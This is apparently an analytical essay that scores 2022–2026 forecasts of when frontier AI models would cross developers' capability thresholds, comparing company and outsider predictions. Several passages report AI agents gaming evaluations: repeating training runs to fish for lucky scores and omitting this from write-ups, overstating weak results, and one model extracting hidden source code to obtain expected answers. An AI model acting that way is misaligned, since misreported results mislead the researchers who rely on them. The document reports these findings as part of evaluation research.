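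It is sensible to count expectations because benchmark scores show how good a model is only after the research behind it has finished. A company that waits for the scores to confirm a faster trend will always be late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators.

But the policy sets no time limit on "expect". On a literal reading, a company could declare the threshold met today because it believes AI will greatly speed up research in 2030. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The material that METR could not publish also included forecasts about future models. The November declaration therefore depends on the kind of evidence that outsiders are least able to examine.

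The declaration is also neither a precautionary ruling nor an ordinary finding, because Anthropic based it on where it expected its research to go.

Mowshowitz (2026) criticized the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He accepted Anthropic's ruling that the model fell short of CB-2, but objected to its ruling on automated research and accused the company of gaslighting its readers. He pointed out that days earlier METR had estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three.

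His objection is strong in one respect. The pace of progress depends on a series of models and the people who build them, so no single model can double it the way it can pass a biology test. By ruling only that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, Anthropic left the more important question for another document. A reader who saw only the system card on 9 November would have been misled about where the company stood, because the next day Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

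The evidence that Mythos 5.2 itself had crossed the threshold was weaker. METR's estimate of 1.9 was consistent with a true value above or below two. METR (2026) had also tested an early version of the model in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that test, though METR approved the final text.

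When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's policy commits the company to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for threats, and systematically check its models' alignment. Anthropic must also publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI's framework requires a halt for a Critical model. Because Anthropic's requirements are milder, it was easier for the company to declare a crossing early.

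### Scoring the claims

| Kind of claim | Claim | Date in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence was weak | METR: the February report does not establish that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | May | Borne out, as a complaint about evidence |
| Evidence was weak | METR: the public August report understates the acceleration | 5 November | Borne out, as a complaint about evidence |
| Over the threshold | METR: the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed | 5 November | Cannot be decided |
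| Over the threshold | Cotra: the threshold looks already crossed | By 9 November | Borne out |
| Over the threshold | Mowshowitz: Anthropic was wrong not to rule a crossing with Mythos 5.2 | 11 November | Right about the threshold but early or wrong about the model |
| Future pace | Greenblatt: a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Before 5 November | Not borne out |
| Future pace | Todd: Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 | By 9 November | Cannot be decided |

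METR has the best record on the quality of the evidence. What Anthropic had published in February justified METR's complaint about the survey. METR's complaint about the August report is even easier to confirm, because Anthropic had conceded in the private version that it might already have passed a factor of two.

By Anthropic's own ruling, Cotra was right that the company had met the threshold. But she based her judgment on acceleration that METR had already measured, while Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models, so the ruling does not confirm that her reason was correct. She and Mowshowitz also deserve little credit for foresight, because both were interpreting METR's results after publication, and by then Anthropic had already warned that it might soon cross the threshold.

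The verdict on Greenblatt is less certain than the table suggests, because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3. But METR's central estimate and Anthropic's declaration both suggest his figure was too low.

Mowshowitz's August prediction that Anthropic would rewrite or ignore an inconvenient threshold did not come true in this case. By 12 November, the company had declared the threshold met under the wording it adopted in July. But his prediction covered only crossings that seemed harmless, and Anthropic may not consider this one harmless.

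Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's internal figures and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Full automation would meet the threshold in the other way, by replacing the company's researchers. In its November system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing them.

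## Which predicted crossings failed to happen or cannot be scored?

Todd's forecast about Claude can be proved wrong because it has a date, but few outside warnings about risk thresholds have one. William Saunders and Yoshua Bengio both issued warnings in September 2024, while California was deciding on SB 1047. Neither said when a model would cross a threshold, so no later event can prove them wrong.

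Few predictions clearly failed, and in most of those cases the forecaster underestimated the models. Claims that AI can already do AI research are the most likely to have been premature, because OpenAI repeatedly determined that its models fell short and outside researchers found the same weaknesses.

### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's AI research threshold is High capability in AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

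| Date | Model | OpenAI's ruling on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Below High |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |

OpenAI introduced five replacement tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that models were close to the top score on one older test and that another contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions.

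One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

In another test, the model gets one graphics chip and tries to shorten the training of a small language model. Its score is the percentage of the original training time that it removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so training takes just over a quarter of the original time. GPT-6 Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautioned that tuning a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a very large one.

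Latent Space, a newsletter for people who build software with AI, made the closest thing to an outside claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached High. Its writers had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. On the day of the release, they placed Astra in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". OpenAI gave the High rating to Astra's successor 75 days later. The newsletter's claim cannot be scored against that rating, because an AI engineer usually builds products with existing models, while OpenAI's threshold concerns engineers who help create new ones. The writers also didn't mention the threshold, and they considered themselves unqualified to discuss the scientific and safety tests.

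Latent Space also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, saw Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern ranks well below a mid-career engineer, so his view is consistent with the September ruling.

Mowshowitz found the November rating unsurprising and praised OpenAI for admitting it. The company described GPT-6.2 Astra only as the first High model it was deploying externally, so an unreleased model may have crossed the threshold earlier.

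### Agents with a research project of their own

In two studies from 2026, AI agents worked on a research question on their own. In both, they fell well short of human researchers.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and full use of a computer and the internet. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

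The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also managed the projects badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. As instructed, they had other AI systems review their drafts, but in dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The human authors later made many of the same complaints. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research.

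Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Ordinary anonymous review can be inconsistent too. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the agents' papers were too poor for bias to have mattered much. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

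The other study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether agents could invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. It compared their results with those of a recent technique invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique.

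Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from practices outside the task's scope. Adjusting for both lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Either write-up would have misled a researcher who relied on it, so a person has to check the work, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

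Newer models did not solve the task either, although GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably had an advantage, since both showed signs of having memorised the human paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Both models had trouble carrying out an idea they appeared to have memorised, so a lack of original ideas can't be the only obstacle.

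Epoch's test is narrow too, because it compares the models with only one invention. That invention was good enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new training technique would presumably also fall short of it.

### Do these failures contradict the High rating?

The two studies are strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not do AI research by themselves. They don't show that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as High, because that threshold is about assisting human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues' agents succeeded at the engineering but failed at choosing what to investigate and recognising when an approach wasn't working, which is mostly a research scientist's job. If anything, that study suggests that models were getting close to High in the summer but were still far from Critical.

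OpenAI had advertised a benefit of the kind used to define High. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, it announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Sol's 81-page system card did not mention this. One such saving doesn't establish that every researcher had the equivalent of a good engineer, but it was relevant to the ruling, so the system card should have included it when explaining that ruling.

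A METR pilot shows how a model that fails on its own can still speed people up. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Fable 5 is the same model whose method brought no gain in Epoch's test, but the tasks were very different, since anyone can time a script, while a new training method may take many experiments to assess. The pilot also compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI.

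Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra itself give a mixed picture. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, report results on 45 research tasks that about 60 AI researchers contributed. Each task has a starting solution and a best possible score, and the result is the share of the gap that the model closes:

(model's score − starting score) ÷ (best possible score − starting score)

If the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the model gets 74%, the model has closed 63 of the 89 points between the starting solution and a perfect score, or 71%. GPT-6.2 Astra led the 13 models with an average of 29.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4%, and GPT-6 Astra averaged between 25% and 26%. On tasks in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

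Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The scores fit that conclusion but exaggerate the remaining distance, because the maximum score may be unattainable. No language model can predict text with zero error, for example. The more interesting result for OpenAI's ruling is that the two Astra models scored only about four points apart, although one is below the High threshold and the other is above it. The o3 and ChatGPT agent models were similarly close in biology.

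Epoch AI also tried GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This is some evidence against the High rating, since OpenAI's definition compares the model with a very good engineer. But Epoch's work is different from OpenAI's, and an assistant can be valuable to a researcher without being good enough to hire.

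### Google's research thresholds

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and has one for automating AI research and another for accelerating it. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google had listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

That forecast is still open, but it specifies an event and a deadline, so anyone will be able to score it. Its Brier score will be 0.10 if no crossing occurs and 0.48 if one does. For some other developers' models, there would be no ruling to test claims against. In June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of nothing that xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published about whether they tested for biological risk.

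### People who expected no crossing

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and give too low a chance to something that then happens. The clearest example comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
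|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

None of these results is a risk threshold, but they show that people with excellent general forecasting records expected models to progress much more slowly than they did. Forecasters with similar records later underestimated models' progress in virology too.

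Predicting that nothing will change often scores well. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, individual participants did no better than this simple rule. One reason is that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen.

The same rule also scores well on threshold rulings. Someone who gave a 5% chance of High to each of the five self-improvement rulings above would have missed the only crossing but still had an average Brier score of 0.18, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A good short-term record also doesn't show whom to trust about larger dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

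In cybersecurity, whether a sceptic was right depends on the exact claim. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in April 2026, but the network was small and weakly defended, so a sceptic could correctly say that the result proved little about strong defences. A prediction that no model would overcome strong defences that year was wrong by 1 September, when OpenAI found Astra Critical.

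Sceptics about automated research have done better so far. Owen and Bye wrote on 9 October that AI was "far from automating AI R&D". Anthropic's declaration a month later that its AI research threshold had been met does not refute them, because Anthropic based it on the pace of progress and its expectations about future models, not on a claim that AI had replaced its researchers.

A description of current models is also a safe kind of statement, because later models can't refute it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post presenting the Kirgis study, has "yet" in its title, and Owen and Bye stressed that progress had been exceptionally fast. These writers avoided the risk of making a prediction with a date, as did many of the people issuing warnings. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which has held up well in biology, was also a judgment about the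 models of its time.

### Persuasion and other thresholds that disappeared

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while two sets of forecasts on it were still open. The median respondent to the AI 2025 survey and the small group on Metaculus had both given a 40% chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for persuasion by the end of the year.

OpenAI had decided to track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. None of these involves deciding whether a model has reached a capability level.

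Binksmith and colleagues planned to resolve the survey question as ambiguous. On a strict reading, it could instead resolve as No, because it asked whether OpenAI would report a High rating and OpenAI did not. A No would add a score of 0.16 for the 40% forecast and lower the group's average from 0.2575 to 0.233, slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

Voiding the question is still the better choice. Respondents were predicting how persuasive models would become and how OpenAI would rate them, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasiveness less than four months into the year. Scoring the question as No would reward respondents who leaned towards No for an outcome that had nothing to do with their reasons. It would also let a developer turn any warning about a threshold into a failed prediction by deleting the threshold.

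The April revision removed other thresholds with less notice. The old weapons category covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but the new one covers only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics for which it was still working out how harm might occur and how to test for it. A forecast that a model would reach High by helping with a radiological weapon can therefore no longer be scored either.

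The old model autonomy category also disappeared. AI self-improvement became a category with thresholds, while long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt became research topics. This is partly why nobody could settle the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy.

A prediction with a clear threshold still cannot be scored if the measurement is unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success overstates the model's skill at the task, but counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating.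 A forecast of a particular task length would have been right or wrong depending on that choice.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Forecasts that depend on a test score may therefore become harder to settle as models approach the thresholds.

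### How complete is the list of failures?

The table lists dated or otherwise checkable expectations that turned out wrong. It leaves out forecasts with middling probabilities, because a 30% forecast is not a failure just because the event occurs.

| Who | When | Expectation | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 | Too low |
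| Biology experts and superforecasters | By early 2025 | Most expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030 | o3 did so by April 2025 | Too low |
| One forecaster on Metaculus | July 2025 | OpenAI first reports High in biology in April 2026 | OpenAI did so in July 2025 | Too low |
| Greenblatt | Before November 2026 | AI speeds up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's overall judgment was about 2 times | Too low |
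| Subject experts and superforecasters | Before the results of February 2026 | AI raises novices' laboratory success from 12% to 27% | 6.6% succeeded without AI and 5.2% with it | Too high |
| Johnston | 25 July 2026 | The models in the Hugging Face break-in appear to be Critical | OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and it failed AISI's test | Too high, for Sol |

Only the last row contains a claim that a named developer's model was over a threshold when later evidence indicated it was below. Even that example is doubtful, because Johnston may have meant only the prototype that did most of the attacking.

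Four errors were too low and two too high, but this doesn't show that outsiders generally underestimate AI, because false alarms are much less likely to be recorded than low forecasts. Three of the four low errors come from a tournament, a survey and a forecasting website, where the organisers asked for numbers in advance and kept all the answers. Warnings that a model is dangerous usually appear in testimony, newsletters and comments to reporters. They seldom include a deadline, and nobody has to publish a correction when a year passes without a crossing.

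Models improved very quickly between 2022 and 2026, so low forecasts failed. If progress had stalled, the same forecasting habits would have produced more false alarms.

The table also has large gaps. It contains no dated predictions from the campaign over SB 1047, no claims that a particular Google, xAI or Chinese model had crossed a biological or cyber threshold, and no named replies to Claude Mythos Preview. Adding three dated warnings from 2024 whose deadlines passed without a crossing would be enough to put the false alarms ahead.

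## Did developers predict their own crossings better than outsiders?

Most of the forecasts that proved too low came from people who could see only published results. OpenAI and Anthropic could also see unpublished results, and both sometimes announced that their models would soon cross a threshold. These announcements show how much notice better-informed forecasters gave.

### Six forecasts of four crossings

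| Developer | Date | Forecast | Ruling that followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | A "substantial probability" that its next model may require ASL-3 safeguards | 22 May 2025, precautionary | About 3 months |
| OpenAI | 25 February 2025 | Models will cross High in biology "in the near future" | 17 July 2025, precautionary | 142 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Much the same as in February | 17 July 2025 | 92 days |
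| OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | Some successors to o3 will reach High in biology | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI | 18 November 2025 | Models will cross High in cybersecurity "in the near future" | 5 February 2026, precautionary | 79 days |
| Anthropic | 2 November 2026 | It "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold | 10 November 2026, based on expected future models | 8 days |

OpenAI's three statements on biology amount to one forecast, which it made in February, repeated in April and narrowed in June. In the February system card for deep research, its web research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

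The evidence at that point was mixed. With its refusals removed and web access turned on, the model scored 62% on SecureBio's virology questions, 21 points above GPT-4o. But the best score on the rewritten ProtocolQA questions was 28%, below the expert median of 42%. OpenAI forecast a crossing anyway because it expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. Some AI 2025 respondents had failed to extend the trend this way when they forecast the Cybench score.

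In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, but he didn't say when. OpenAI published the cyber forecast five months later, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

Anthropic made its first forecast when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. Nobody in Anthropic's trials produced a convincing weapons plan without critical failures, even with the model's help. But Anthropic also saw the model make fewer mistakes at critical steps and start to match or beat people on several automated biology tests.

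### Forecasts that could hardly fail

All six forecasts came true, but none of them had a deadline. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about "the near future" for biology in February 2025 and for cybersecurity in November, and the crossings came 142 and 79 days later, respectively. A year would probably also have fit the phrase. Between each forecast and the crossing, OpenAI released other models that it did not rate High (o3 and o4-mini for biology, GPT-5.2-Codex for cybersecurity), so a prediction that its next model would cross would have been wrong both times.

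Anthropic did make a forecast about its next model specifically, but hedged it twice by saying there was a "substantial probability" that the model "may" require the safeguards. That wording could mean 50% or 70%. At 50%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, no better than an uninformed guess, while at 70% it has a better score of 0.09.

The table is also a biased sample, because it starts from crossings that happened and works back to the warnings. If a developer had said a crossing was near and none had followed, that warning would be much easier to overlook.

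In its February 2025 system card, OpenAI described plans for harder cyber tests, including a simulated network, under the heading "Preparing for High Risk". It did not predict when a model would reach High in cybersecurity, and noted that none came close enough even on its most generous count. A reader could easily have mistaken the heading for a forecast that a crossing was near, and would then have thought OpenAI nearly a year early, since the first High cyber ruling came 345 days later.

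Anthropic did ask staff about a fixed period of three months in its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. But it rewrote the threshold before the three months were up, so the answers were never checked against a later ruling.

Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus, Zinner reports, that it had previously recognised an acceleration of its own research only after it happened. This weakens the assumption that a company always knows its own situation, although Anthropic failed to notice a change rather than forecasting it wrongly. METR calls the AI research threshold an early warning threshold, and a warning is much less useful if it comes after the event.

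### When the forecaster makes the ruling

Anthropic largely made its own forecast about ASL-3 come true. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. After that decision, the forecast could fail only if the company changed its mind.

The decision makes the forecast almost useless as a test of foresight, though it was a sensible way to handle the risk. Anthropic explained that the decision let it develop and test the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also made the protections easier to put in place by dropping the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders.

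OpenAI had a different kind of control over its cyber forecast. In the same November system card, it brought together the three tests that GPT-5.3-Codex would be the first to pass, so it knew which results would matter and how far its current models were from them. Outsiders who read about the tests could not run them on the next model.

The companies also set the standard of proof. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence, so an outsider forecasting that decision had to estimate both how capable the model would be and how much doubt OpenAI would tolerate. OpenAI had to estimate only the model's capability, since it could decide for itself how much doubt to tolerate.

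A public forecast has some value as a commitment, even when the forecaster controls the outcome. OpenAI had a commercial interest in later crossings, because a High rating brings restrictions. But after it announced in June 2025 that successors to o3 would reach High, continuing to rate more capable models below the threshold would have been harder to defend.

### Unreleased models and the choice of date

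Developers also know about models that the public has not seen. OpenAI gave its June 2025 warning 29 days before it released ChatGPT agent, so it was probably already working with the model or something close to it. A forecast made so close to release is partly a report of early test results.

The advantage was larger for the AI research threshold, because Anthropic used some of its strongest models only internally. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Peter Wildeford, one of the three people who had questioned OpenAI's cyber rating in July, also wrote that the acceleration is visible only to people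 who take the internal models into account.

Developers can also stay silent until they are nearly certain. Zinner reports that METR calculated, from figures in Anthropic's private risk report, that progress was already almost twice as fast on 15 July 2026. The company published a milder version in August and did not warn of an imminent crossing until 2 November. The eight-day interval in the table therefore measures how long the public had to prepare and is weak evidence of how early Anthropic saw the crossing coming.

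Anthropic's plans to sell shares probably influenced the dates of both November statements. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) describes the 2 November filing as mainly an update of the company's accounts, with new text about the threshold among the risks to investors. That filing left the share price blank. The ruling came in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. A company has good reason to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so "may imminently meet" was weaker evidence there than it would have been in a system card.

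Anthropic had given a vaguer signal in June, in *When AI builds itself*. It reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and warned that AI able to design and develop its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". But such AI would be far more advanced than a doubling in the pace of progress requires, and Anthropic did not mention that that nearer threshold might be only months away.

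Short notice matters because outsiders also need time to prepare. In June 2025, OpenAI was planning a July meeting with non-profits and government researchers to discuss the risks and opportunities of more capable models in biology. It made its High ruling in July too. Its February forecast was more useful to outsiders because it came nearly five months before the ruling and urged society to strengthen the physical security of dangerous materials.

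### Did outsiders give earlier notice?

On biology, Righetti and the *International AI Safety Report* had both raised concerns before OpenAI's February 2025 forecast, but neither predicted that an OpenAI model would cross a particular threshold. The AI 2025 respondents gave such a crossing a probability of only 30%. Their survey closed five weeks before OpenAI published its forecast in the deep research system card, so they could not have used it.

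On 8 July 2025, after three public warnings from OpenAI, the Metaculus forecasters still gave only a 40% chance that it would report High by the end of the year. OpenAI did so nine days later. An 80% forecast based on those warnings would have had a Brier score of 0.04, compared with their 0.36. OpenAI had never promised a crossing in 2025, but developers' forecasts were useful evidence, and this small group seems to have given them too little weight.

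Manifold traders did better on ASL-3. On 31 January 2025, weeks before Anthropic published its forecast, they put the chance of an ASL-3 model that year at 53%. That is about as informative as Anthropic's "substantial probability", but the traders gave a number and a deadline. Although their question was easier to satisfy, their forecast is more impressive than Anthropic's because they had no access to the company's tests and no say in its decision. By 17 May they had raised their estimate to 81%, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's public warning.

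The outside forecast closest to the High cyber ruling was the AI 2025 survey's question about Medium, which OpenAI had settled by February 2025. OpenAI's November warning was therefore much more specific than anything in the survey.

For Critical cyber capability, however, outsiders came first. Calvin and Johnston raised the possibility of a Critical model 13 days before OpenAI's precautionary ruling on Astra. But they were judging a model that already existed, relied on OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in, and did not predict Astra's rating.

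METR came closest to warning of a crossing that a developer had not signalled. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Six months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met because of acceleration, without claiming full automation. METR's objection also came a month before Anthropic's June essay and nearly six months before the warning in the prospectus.

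For the autumn study, however, Anthropic gave METR training metrics, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, so METR was not an ordinary outsider. METR published its results on 5 November, three days after Anthropic's warning, but had to let Anthropic redact non-public information before publication. Anthropic could therefore have known of the findings when it wrote the warning, though it is unclear from the dates whether the findings influenced it.

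METR had also raised acceleration only as a possibility, without giving a probability or a date. Its team had not expected as much acceleration as it later measured.
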